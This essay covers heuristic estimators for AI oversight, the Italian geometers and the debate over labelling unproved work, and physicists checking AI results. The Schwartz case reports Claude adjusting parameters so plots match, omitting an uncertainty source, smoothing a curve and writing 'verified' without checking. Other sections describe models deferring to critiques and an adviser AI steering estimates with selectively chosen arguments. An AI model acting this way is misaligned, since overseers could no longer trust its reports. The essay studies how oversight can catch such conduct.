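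No known estimator has all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want, and simple attempts fail quickly. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, a simple estimator presumes that it is zero. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible for a square. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance fixes this by raising the estimate to 0.42. In more complicated cases, nobody knows a fix that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

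An estimator could satisfy the iterated property by recognising questions about its own output and handling them as a special case, without becoming any better at estimating. The 2024 work replaced the estimator's estimate of its own errors with its average error over many problems, but combining even simple estimates correctly then required calculations that may be infeasible.

### Why use this on AI systems?

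Developers learn how a large neural network behaves mostly by running it on many examples. This works badly for failures that are very rare or that occur only in situations nobody has tried. A formal proof would cover every case, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that people will find proofs of even simple properties of quite small networks. Interpretability researchers try to understand a network's internal workings, which requires that a person be able to make sense of them. A heuristic argument in a formal language would not have to establish its conclusion with certainty, and no person would have to understand it.

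The Alignment Research Center's 2025 progress report *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that flags an AI's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Finding that by testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three chances separately takes about three million. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimate further.

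The example also shows how much the estimate depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A network that behaves badly for a reason is likely to satisfy several conditions at once, so presuming independence in such a case would be dangerous without an analysis to support it.

ARC's answer, which it calls the no-coincidence principle, is that if something happens that a simple heuristic argument makes extremely improbable, there is a structural reason, which can be stated in a better heuristic argument. Number theory gives this some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that when primes are counted up to some limit, those leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 usually slightly outnumber those leaving remainder 1. The explanation, which took many decades to find, is that the two remainders should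 balance when powers of primes are counted along with the primes. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must tend towards remainder 3.

Christiano and colleagues believe most well-studied patterns of this kind now have such an explanation, though they doubt anyone could prove the principle for an interesting estimator. Even if the principle is true, an overseer has to find the better argument before relying on the estimate, and finding it took half a century for Cramér's model.

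### Results since 2022

ARC has since adopted a narrower goal, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the principle is that for any type of network there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as random testing for the same amount of computing. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. Sampling suggests that its average output is near 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default of zero would count the output on every untested input as 0 until someone supplied a reason for the pattern.

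By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Jacob Hilton's ARC talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work in which methods that used a network's internals beat simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

The clearest result so far is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied a simple type of network whose connection strengths, or weights, are random, and estimated its average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. Their method tracks statistics called cumulants. The first are averages, the next are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from the bell curve. The calculation has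 three steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Pass them through each layer of the network in turn, ignoring cumulants above a chosen order.
3. Read off the average at the output. For more accuracy, repeat with a higher order.

Like the correction for twin primes, this method starts from a simple random picture and adds the connections that matter most. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, across amounts of computation that differed by a factor of ten million. Wu and colleagues also proved that, at high accuracy, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The method did best on rare events, and its lead grew as they became rarer.

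The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and random weights, and the method gets worse as networks get deeper. Random weights are the favourable case, as the twin primes are once the small primes are accounted for. Training puts structure into the weights, and an estimator that ignores this structure could go wrong as the argument about cubes did. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve the estimates, again for networks with random weights.

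### Objections

Some of the frankest criticism comes from inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026. The account says that "mechanistic" has no clear definition and that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and feeding it to an estimator. It says continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also hoped to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reason, such as predicting a smiling face on camera because someone will tamper with the camera. Nobody has stated this idea as a precise conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

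Finding an explanation may be much harder than using one. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, an explanation might exist but be too hard to find. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It expects this to take about as much computing as the training itself, but has not shown that the method works.

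Another difficulty is that no analysis of a network can reveal what real users will send it, such as how often they will ask for homework help. ARC accepts that developers must learn this from samples. It defends sampling here because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool developers, whereas training may have made the network look good to them.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* itself raises perhaps the most serious objection for an overseer. Suppose Y is the sum of 100 unknown terms, half of them +1 and half −1. The default estimate of zero is exactly right. An adviser who calculates only the +1 terms can raise the estimate to 50, even though every calculation is correct.

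Giving the other side a turn does not solve this. Suppose 100 of 300 terms are +2 and the rest are −1, so the sum is again zero. Two advisers take turns, each revealing one term that favours their side. After 50 turns each, the estimate is 100 − 50 = 50, because each argument for a high total counts twice as much as each argument for a low one. The estimate gets close to zero again only when nearly all the terms have been revealed. For some infinite sums, it never settles on the right answer.

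Christiano and colleagues suspect that this problem affects only badly behaved quantities, but have not proved it. Correcting for it would require knowing how the adviser chose the arguments, which a heuristic estimator does not take into account. An overseer who gets every argument from the same AI would need another way to find out how the AI chose them.

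## Labelling speculation: the Italian geometers and the 1993 proposal

Number theorists who use Cramér's model say openly that their results are guesses. In the first half of the twentieth century, leading Italian geometers published some of their guesses as theorems, and in time even specialists could not be sure which results had sound proofs. In 1993, two mathematicians used this history to argue that authors should label unproved work. The replies they received bear on whether labels would help an overseer sort an AI's claims.

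### How the Italian school became unreliable

Algebraic geometers study curves, surfaces and other shapes that polynomial equations define. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led the Italian school, which did its best work before the First World War. They studied surfaces over the complex numbers, which have four ordinary dimensions, so nobody can picture them directly. According to the school's own account, quoted in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), they tested the properties they suspected by building new models and looked for a logical justification only at the end.

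One of their central results, the Fundamental Theorem of algebraic surfaces, concerns how freely curves can move on a surface. For example, attaching a line to each point of a doughnut-shaped curve (over the complex numbers, a curve looks like an ordinary surface) produces an algebraic surface on which any of the lines can slide round the doughnut to the position of any other. On simpler surfaces, a single ratio of polynomials can describe any such motion, but here it cannot. Each surface also has a number q, its irregularity, which is the difference between two numbers that each extend the idea of "number of holes" from curves to surfaces. In the example these numbers are 0 and −1, so q is 1. The theorem states that q always equals the number of independent motions that a single ratio of polynomials cannot describe.

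Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. Both considered curves "infinitely close" to a given curve and assumed that each one was the start of a genuine motion. That assumption can fail. Suppose a point must lie on both the parabola y = x² and the line y = 0. If we move it a tiny distance ε along the line from the origin, it misses the parabola by only ε², which is zero to first order. The point therefore appears free to move in a first-order calculation, even though the parabola and the line meet only at the origin.

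*Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) recounts that geometers accepted the two proofs for about fifteen years. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem in 1910 using methods from calculus, so its truth was no longer in question when Severi pointed out the gap in 1921. But the Italians wanted a proof by their own methods, and the attempts went on for decades.

| Year | Author | Outcome |
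|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | Unjustified assumption |
| 1905 | Severi | Same assumption |
| 1910 | Poincaré | Correct, using calculus |
| 1938 | Beniamino Segre | Error beyond repair |
| 1942 | Enriques | Right ideas, no precise definitions |
| 1942 | Severi | Error beyond repair |
| 1960s | David Mumford, using Alexander Grothendieck's theory | Correct, using algebra |

The Fundamental Theorem was at least true, but some of Severi's later results were false. In 1946 he published a supposed proof that a surface of degree six in three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth later constructed such a surface with 65. In 1934 Severi had claimed that a finite number of parameters is always enough to describe the different sets of points on a surface, where two sets count as the same if a certain kind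 of continuous motion turns one into the other. Mumford showed in 1968 that for many surfaces no finite number is enough.

De Toffoli and Fontanari explain the decline by distinguishing rigour from what a community accepts as rigorous. In a healthy field the two nearly coincide, but in Italy they diverged. Severi's position made this worse. His careful work before the First World War earned him a high reputation, but afterwards he relied increasingly on his own confidence. As the founder and lifelong president of Italy's national institute for advanced mathematics, he could publish and teach doubtful results with little resistance. Anyone who judged his papers of the 1940s by his early record would have trusted them too much.

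In 1889 Castelnuovo had stated a better rule, that it is useful to apply an unproved principle to a hard problem "provided one explicitly declares what is admitted and what is proven". Severi did not follow this rule, and Enriques followed it only some of the time. In his last book Enriques warned readers where his arguments were less solid, but Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, points out that he called his main argument for the Fundamental Theorem "fully rigorous" even though he could not define "infinitely close".

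Castelnuovo prepared that book for publication after Enriques died in 1946. He added a note that the argument had many gaps but contained ideas that someone might complete. Mumford once assumed that the Italians were irrevocably stuck, but now credits Enriques with a nearly complete proof. Castelnuovo's note therefore correctly labelled the argument as incomplete but promising, while Enriques's own label was wrong.

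Oscar Zariski, a former student of Castelnuovo, and André Weil began rebuilding the subject on algebraic foundations, and Jean-Pierre Serre and Grothendieck took their work much further. At the international congress of 1954, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi so often that he could not finish his talk. Mathematicians kept much of the older work but abandoned Severi's false theorems and the school's standard of proof. Kunihiko Kodaira and a group led by Igor Shafarevich reworked Enriques's classification of surfaces in modern terms, and the Fundamental Theorem finally got an algebraic proof.

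### Jaffe and Quinn's four harms

Jaffe and Quinn wrote that the Italian school "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation", and used it as one of several cautionary tales. They called speculative work "theoretical mathematics" by analogy with physics, where experimenters check what theorists propose. They argued that proof plays the role of experiment in mathematics. String theorists were producing mathematics that no laboratory could test, so mathematicians had taken on the experimenters' role of checking it, but the two groups had no agreed rules for working together.

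Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation presented as unproved, such as the Weil conjectures and the Riemann hypothesis, which had inspired whole fields. They were concerned with speculation presented as established, and they listed four harms.

Speculation can go astray if nobody corrects it by trying to prove it. Jaffe and Quinn thought this was most likely when authors would not admit that their work was uncertain.

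Second, other researchers cannot tell which parts of the literature are reliable, so they fall back on crude rules, such as treating every paper by Edward Witten as speculative. Jaffe and Quinn thought this rule undervalued Witten's work, but they expected cautious readers to keep using such rules unless authors gave them something better.

The third harm is a "dead area", where a theorist has claimed full credit and nobody else has much reason to finish the work. Someone who writes out the missing proof gets credit for filling in details of another person's theorem, not for establishing a conjecture. Jaffe had seen something similar in 1973, when Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory that he was trying to prove with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. The announcement delayed a proof, because the three resumed work only after two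 years had passed with no sign of one. They eventually found two proofs of their own, and Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

The fourth harm is to students. Successful speculators usually get their intuition from years of disciplined work. A student who sees only the speculation may copy the style without the training that makes it work.

Jaffe and Quinn's remedies were meant to ensure "truth in advertising":

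- In speculative work, authors should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof".
- The title and abstract should contain a word such as "speculative". The warning would then appear wherever later papers cited the work.
- A major share of the credit should go to whoever proves the result.
- Journals should publish announcements only as summaries of full papers that they or another journal have already accepted.

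### Was there any harm?

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published fifteen replies in 1994. The physicist Daniel Friedan asked whether there was any evidence that mathematics was suffering. He doubted that mathematicians found it hard to judge for themselves how rigorous a paper was.

Some of the history supports him. In *False theorems in print?*, Mumford (1994) passed on a letter from the mathematician Barry Mazur about what happens to wrong results. Mazur described a paper by the geometer Ugo Morin whose main claim was false. Gino Fano, another member of the Italian school, cited it often but used only the correct parts. Zariski, however, relied on work of Severi's to prove a theorem about plane curves, and the theorem, though true, later needed a new proof.

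Some of the cautionary examples are also disputed. Jaffe and Quinn blamed Poincaré's intuitive 1895 paper for the slow start of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. Morris Hirsch answered that Poincaré had been as rigorous as he could be by the standards of the time, and had repaired his errors when a younger mathematician pointed them out. Hirsch thought topology developed slowly because other fields had little use for it yet. The Italian example is better supported, since even Armand Borel, who opposed the article's main argument, agreed that the lack of solid foundations had harmed Italian geometry.

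Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that their critics were mostly leading mathematicians, who could separate good work from bad without help, while most people who use mathematics rely on the written literature. They drew on a reply by the historian Jeremy Gray, who had pointed out that people far from the main research centres do not know how heavily experts discount some published claims. They added that later generations are in the same position.

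Atiyah, one of the most prominent critics, unintentionally gave an example when he listed results from physics "which now have rigorous proofs". His list included information about rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds, the subject of the mirror symmetry predictions. By 1994 mathematicians had confirmed those predictions only for the lowest degrees. Atiyah may have meant only the confirmed cases, but a reader outside the field could not have known that.

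### Would labels do more harm than good?

Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but found the article too authoritarian. He wrote that new ideas are often dubious at first and that mathematicians need to explore them in a "more buccaneering style". He also objected to reserving most of the credit for proofs. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his famous theorem was faulty, but mathematicians rightly honoured him for the idea after others had corrected the proof. Benoit Mandelbrot compared the proposals to a police state and thought they would drive gifted people out of mathematics.

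Jaffe and Quinn answered that labelling speculation as speculation would not suppress it. That is a fair reply about the labels but a weaker one about how to divide credit, because how hard the proof is compared with the idea varies. Albert Schwarz noted that proofs in one part of quantum field theory are often a hundred times harder than the heuristic arguments, while elsewhere a careful student could supply the missing steps.

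Saunders Mac Lane thought the proposal gave speculation too much room. He held that work was not mathematics until someone had proved it. He also rejected the comparison between proof and experiment, because instruments can mislead and later experiments can overturn earlier ones, whereas a proof is permanent. Witten wrote mainly to defend string theory as physics and said almost nothing about labels, though he used one when he wrote that the theory's consistency rested on "overwhelming circumstantial evidence, not a mathematical theorem".

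Gray raised the most serious difficulty for labels. As far as he knew, all the mathematicians in the cautionary tales had done their best to present correct statements. An author who believes that an argument is a proof will call its conclusion a theorem, and a referee who shares the author's intuition will agree. Enriques's use of "fully rigorous" is an example. Gray also worried that a respectable label for unproved work would tempt good mathematicians to stop before they had tried their hardest to prove it.

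Schwarz objected that "conjecture" covers too much. In 1987 he had suggested that a quantity used to tell knots apart could be obtained from quantum field theory. A year later Witten gave a detailed heuristic derivation, which inspired hundreds of papers. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rules, both would be conjectures. Schwarz proposed grades instead:

| Grade | What the author declares |
|---|---|
| A | The paper contains a complete rigorous proof |
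| B | The author has detailed proofs, but the paper omits or only sketches them |
| C | The paper is for physicists, and the proofs are easy to make rigorous |
| D | The proofs are rigorous but rely on earlier results that have only heuristic proofs |
| E | The proof has gaps, and the author believes that filling them needs no essentially new idea |
| F | The proof is heuristic, and its methods cannot give a rigorous one |

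Parisi's spin-glass formula of 1979 would have been graded F, and Enriques's argument for the Fundamental Theorem should probably have been graded E. Even E might have been too generous, since Mumford says the argument needed Grothendieck's tools. Unlike the other grades, E is partly a forecast of how hard the remaining work will be.

Two other replies suggested labels that did not depend only on the author. René Thom, whose own work was among the cautionary tales, called labelling "an excellent idea". He proposed marking work still open to correction with a cradle, and work whose author claimed full rigour with a tombstone. A third label, a temple, could be awarded only by an outside body. Hirsch, perhaps half joking, wanted each theorem to carry a date and a number between 0 and 1 for its validity. The number would depend on the kind of proof, its age, and the validity of the earlier theorems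 it used. Belief in the theorem would decline if thirty years passed without an independent proof.

### Thurston on proof and understanding

Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised William Thurston, who studied three-dimensional spaces. His geometrization conjecture states, roughly, that every such space can be cut into pieces, each with one of a few standard geometries. He had proved it for a large class of spaces. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that the proof was never fully published and that the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

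In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston disputed both the description and the idea of progress behind it. He argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of this. As evidence, he described his earlier work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He had proved several major theorems and published the most important. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. Thurston did not think he had exhausted the subject. His papers assumed background that few readers had, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn.

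Published proofs caused this dead area, so labelling unproved work would not have prevented it. Thurston's response does support Jaffe and Quinn's view that credit matters. With geometrization, he spent his time teaching people how he thought. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and held back many proofs, which let others find and publish their own. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture by a different method. Thurston had predicted that the general proof would probably not extend his own.

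Thurston also argued that mathematicians establish reliability mainly by thinking critically about ideas, and only secondarily through documents. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which experts believed was basically correct long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles took about a year to fix with Richard Taylor's help. The experts were right to expect the approach to succeed, but they could not know from the ideas alone whether the proof was complete.

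### Labels for AI claims

Of the four harms, doubt about which parts are reliable applies most directly to an overseer. A mathematician at a major research centre can ask colleagues what they privately think of a result, but an overseer with an AI's write-up often has only the text. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, quote the Leiden Declaration's warning that automated techniques can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are "difficult to distinguish from correct mathematical proofs". Thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration. Treating everything an AI writes as speculation would repeat the crude rule about Witten's papers and ignore the difference between a complete proof and a guess.

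Errors can also spread faster, because an AI can build many results on an unproved one before anyone examines it. Hirsch's idea of calculating validity from earlier results shows how doubts add up. If a conclusion needs ten earlier claims, each independently 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. If the claims all depend on one shared assumption, they may instead be right or wrong together, as the proofs of 1904 and 1905 were.

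Dead areas could also form around an AI's results. The AI does not need credit, but the people who would check its work do, and they have little reason to examine a result that a database already lists as a theorem. An organisation could respond by paying for verification separately and treating a found error as a success. Labels would not solve the problem Thurston met with foliations, where people lost interest because the theorems had already been proved.

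The harm to students is the one least certain to apply to AI. The closest parallel is a developer training a new model on speculative arguments labelled as proofs, which might teach the model the style of a proof without the discipline.

Replacing "theorem" with "conjecture" would help an overseer only if the AI could tell which word applied. Gray's objection applies as strongly to AI as to people, because an AI that misses a gap will label the result a theorem. A more useful label would record who checked the result and how, as Castelnuovo's note on Enriques did. "Proved" would then mean that a named person or a proof checker had examined the argument, and "tested numerically" would come with the range tested.

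Schwarz's grades carry over better, with some changes. Grade B made sense for a busy mathematician who had not had time to write out a proof, but an overseer can ask for the missing details and withhold the grade until the AI supplies them. Grade D matters more than it did in 1994 because it shows which results to recheck when an earlier one fails. The label must therefore stay attached whenever another result uses the claim, which was the purpose of Jaffe and Quinn's warning in the title. Grade E needs the most caution because it is a forecast and could give the AI an excuse to stop early, as Gray feared for mathematicians.

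An overseer can estimate how often results with such a grade are wrong by checking a sample. Suppose an AI gives 200 results grade E, and the overseer picks 20 at random and finds that 5 are wrong. The best estimate is that a quarter of the other 180 are wrong too, although with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

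## AI work in theoretical physics, checked by physicists

A label recording who checked an AI's result is only as reliable as the check. Experts have examined several AI results in theoretical physics from 2025 and 2026 closely enough to show which kinds of check found errors and which missed them. Newer models have since replaced all the models involved, so these cases are better evidence about what kinds of error occur than about how often current models make them.

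### A formula copied from another system

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, spent two weeks supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on a research calculation. He described the work on Anthropic's website the following March. He chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could solve himself. He gave Claude only typed instructions and never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations.

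The problem concerns the debris that sprays out when electrons and positrons collide. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray with one number,

C = 3(ab + bc + ca),

where a, b and c are the shares of the momentum along three perpendicular axes and add up to 1. Two narrow, opposite jets give C = 0, and an even spray in all directions gives C = 1. If only three particles come out, conservation of momentum keeps them in a plane, so c = 0 and C cannot exceed 3/4. The simplest approximation therefore stops abruptly at 3/4. More particles can push C past that point, but the corrections contain logarithms that grow without limit close to it. Physicists deal with them by adding up the largest logarithms from every level of approximation. This requires a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into one part for the initial high-energy event, one for the jets and one for the low-energy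 particles.

After three days Claude had finished 65 of the planned tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations, but when Schwartz read the draft, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for errors. For a later plot, he asked for a band showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out because its effect was too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

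Claude also misreported its own checking, often writing "verified" when it had checked nothing. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to the known simpler results, it produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In one, it justified some coefficients by saying that they were "constructed to satisfy" the condition it was supposed to test. After a few days of corrections, further requests to look for mistakes turned up nothing.

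The most serious mistake, a wrong factorization formula, was still there, and all the later results depended on that formula. Claude had carried part of it over from a different physical system without changing it. Schwartz missed the mistake at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. He then told Claude to derive the part for the jets from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

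Claude borrowed the formula by analogy but did not say so in the draft. Euler announced that he was treating the sine as a polynomial, so Bernoulli knew which step to question. Claude presented guesses as derivations. For example, it stated without derivation that a low-energy particle raises C in proportion to its energy. In fact, the increase near C = 3/4 is about (3/2)k²/(ωQ), where ω is the particle's energy, Q is the total energy and k is the particle's momentum perpendicular to the plane of the other three. A low-energy particle that stays in the plane therefore has almost no effect on C. Claude found the mistake when Schwartz told it to redo that calculation from scratch.

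Schwartz also had Claude run cross-checks that are standard in the field. One uses the fact that splitting the calculation into parts introduces an arbitrary scale, μ, which must drop out of the final answer. If the three parts vary as 4 log μ, −6 log μ and 2 log μ, the total does not depend on μ. If someone replaced the middle part with one from another system that varied as −5 log μ, the total would change with μ, which would reveal an error. Another check expands the final formula in powers of the interaction strength and compares the first terms with direct calculations. Each cross-check revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude had not known which checks to run, but it did each in about five minutes once Schwartz named it.

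Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check Claude's calculations, which Claude wrote out in detail. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Schwartz treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but when he checked the work himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms. In one case, none of the models correctly applied MS-bar, a convention physicists use to remove the infinities that such calculations produce. The convention also removes certain constants, including log(4π), which is about 2.5, but the models left it in.

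Three checkers are much safer than one only if their mistakes are independent, and models trained on similar textbooks and papers may well miss the same errors.

Schwartz published the paper on 5 January 2026 and is satisfied that it is right. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. The final plot closely resembles the one Claude had doctored, so nobody could have told from the plots which to trust.

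### A criterion that tested the wrong property

An error like this can also get past the supervising expert. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* and credited its main idea to OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI executives pointed to it as evidence that AI can contribute original ideas to physics. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) showed that the idea answers a different question from the one in Hsu's paper.

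In standard quantum mechanics, a system changes according to a rule called its Hamiltonian, which does not depend on the system's state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear theory in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state. GPT-5 suggested a way to test whether such theories are compatible with relativity. In relativity, events too far apart for light to connect them have no fixed order. Advancing time at one place and then at a distant one should therefore give the same result as advancing it in the reverse order. Physicists already used this condition for ordinary theories, and GPT-5 proposed extending it to nonlinear ones.

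Oppenheim compared the results for three types of Hamiltonian, each in an ordinary version and in one that depends on the state:

| Type of Hamiltonian | Ordinary version | State-dependent version |
|---|---|---|
| Each term involves a single point | Passes | Passes |
| Terms link distant points instantly | Fails | Fails |
| Terms link distant points with a delay | Fails | Fails |

The two columns are the same, so the criterion detects links between distant points, not nonlinearity. The state-dependent Hamiltonian that passes is Weinberg's, and Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown some 35 years earlier that his theory conflicts with relativity.

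Their reason involves a pair of entangled spins, one held by Alice and one by Bob, that always give opposite results along the same axis. Bob's Hamiltonian includes the state-dependent term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is his spin along the vertical axis and ⟨Z⟩ is its average in the current state. At first ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so the term has no effect. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's is down, ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1, and his Hamiltonian changes at once, however far away he is.

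Alice could use this to send a message. If she measures her spins from many pairs along a tilted axis, half of Bob's spins will point along that axis and half will point the opposite way. The extra term turns the two groups in opposite directions around the vertical, which swings both towards the same side. Bob would then measure a nonzero average spin in that sideways direction. The average is zero when Alice does nothing, so he could tell whether she had measured. GPT-5's criterion cannot detect this signalling because it leaves out both entanglement and measurement.

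Rechecking the algebra would not have exposed the problem, because a calculation can be correct and still address the wrong question. Even Oppenheim missed the problem at first. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he originally called the paper unnecessary because the answer was already known, but wrote that he had no reason to doubt its mathematics. He added the more serious criticism on 7 December 2025, after a closer look. Testing the criterion on Weinberg's theory, where the answer was known, would have revealed the fault without any study of how GPT-5 arrived at the criterion.

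Hsu disputes part of this. In a comment on the blog post, he pointed out that a newer nonlinear theory, by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, fails the new conditions, and suggested that the conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also argued that the question deserves a closer look using quantum field theory, because physicists are still proposing state-dependent theories. Oppenheim's table weakens the first argument, because the Kaplan-Rajendran theory belongs in the bottom row, where the ordinary version fails too, so its failure is not evidence about nonlinearity. Hsu did acknowledge in his paper that the criterion was not sufficient by itself, but Oppenheim considers the paper's proposed addition unwarranted.

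In a companion piece about his method, Hsu described using one model to check another's output. Oppenheim tried a similar check, asking GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the published paper. GPT-5.1 noticed that the paper added nothing new, but none of the three found the faulty criterion. All three agreed when Oppenheim pointed it out, and GPT-5.1 wrote that his challenge "was exactly the right one".

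Oppenheim saw the same pattern with a paper in *Nature* that he and his colleagues had criticised. Models praised the paper and could not find its mistakes even when told there were at least two, but they agreed that it was fatally flawed once they had the critique. An overseer can learn little from this agreement unless the model also rejects bad critiques, which the overseer could test by giving it a false objection.

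### A formula guessed from small cases

In February 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and three colleagues, two of them at OpenAI, released a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It concerns a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. According to standard textbook arguments, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, at least in the simplest approximation. Those arguments assume that the gluons' momenta have no special alignment. The physicists identified a special alignment for which the amplitude is not zero.

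OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how the work was divided:

1. The physicists calculated the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified those expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about twelve hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.
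4. The physicists confirmed the formula analytically against the Berends-Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones.

After step 2 the formula was a guess from a handful of cases, which can be poor evidence. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31 rather than 32. The agreement in step 3 added little evidence by itself, because both models were versions of GPT-5.2 and might have produced the same wrong pattern.

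The recursion provides much stronger evidence. A simple example is the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Each sum is the previous one plus n, and the formula also increases by n at each step, because n(n + 1)/2 − (n − 1)n/2 = n. The formula is right for n = 1, so it is right for every n. Similarly, a formula for the amplitude that has the right starting values and obeys the recursion is right for any number of gluons. A physicist can check both conditions without reading the twelve-hour proof or knowing how GPT-5.2 Pro found the pattern.

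The physicists also tested the formula against the soft theorem, which restricts how an amplitude can behave as one particle's energy falls to zero. This is weaker evidence, because a wrong formula could still behave correctly in that limit. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a research roundup from one of OpenAI's competitors, accepts the result as new but questions how widely the method will apply. The method suits problems where people can work out the small cases and already know a rule that every larger case must obey.

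### The nine-loop amplitude

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to solve an open problem in his old field with computing power that an ordinary academic could afford. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because it needed a lot of computation, not a new idea. By the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic had told him that Claude had solved one of the problems he had listed.

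The problem was to calculate an amplitude for six particles in planar N = 4 super-Yang-Mills theory. Physicists use this theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, to test new methods. They get closer to the exact answer by adding successive corrections called loops, each of which needs far more computation than the last. Lance Dixon of Stanford University and his collaborators had extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel had worked on the fifth, sixth and seventh.

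Claude used their method, known as the bootstrap. *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at six and seven loops* describes starting from a space of candidate functions and finding the amplitude by its symmetries and its predicted behaviour in special situations. A toy version starts with the functions

f(x) = a + bx + cx² + dx³.

Suppose f(x) = a + bx + cx² + dx³. If f must change sign when x does, a and c are zero. If f must also be close to x when x is small, b is 1. If f(1) must be 0, d is −1, which leaves only x − x³. Anyone who also knows that f(2) should be −6 can test this answer, because nobody used that fact to find it.

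According to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the Anthropic physicists gave the public model Fable 5.1 a one-sentence description of the problem and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Over several days, Claude calculated the amplitude by two separate routes, each costing about $1,000 to $2,000. All of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients matched. Dixon then validated the answer independently, and Anthropic made the files public.

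This agreement is much stronger evidence than the agreement among the models that reviewed Schwartz's and Hsu's work. Those reviewers gave verdicts, and any number of them can overlook the same mistake. Two calculations with unrelated bugs would almost certainly disagree somewhere in 100,000 coefficients. Dixon's validation is still important, because Claude carried out both calculations and a misunderstanding of the problem could have produced the same wrong coefficients twice.

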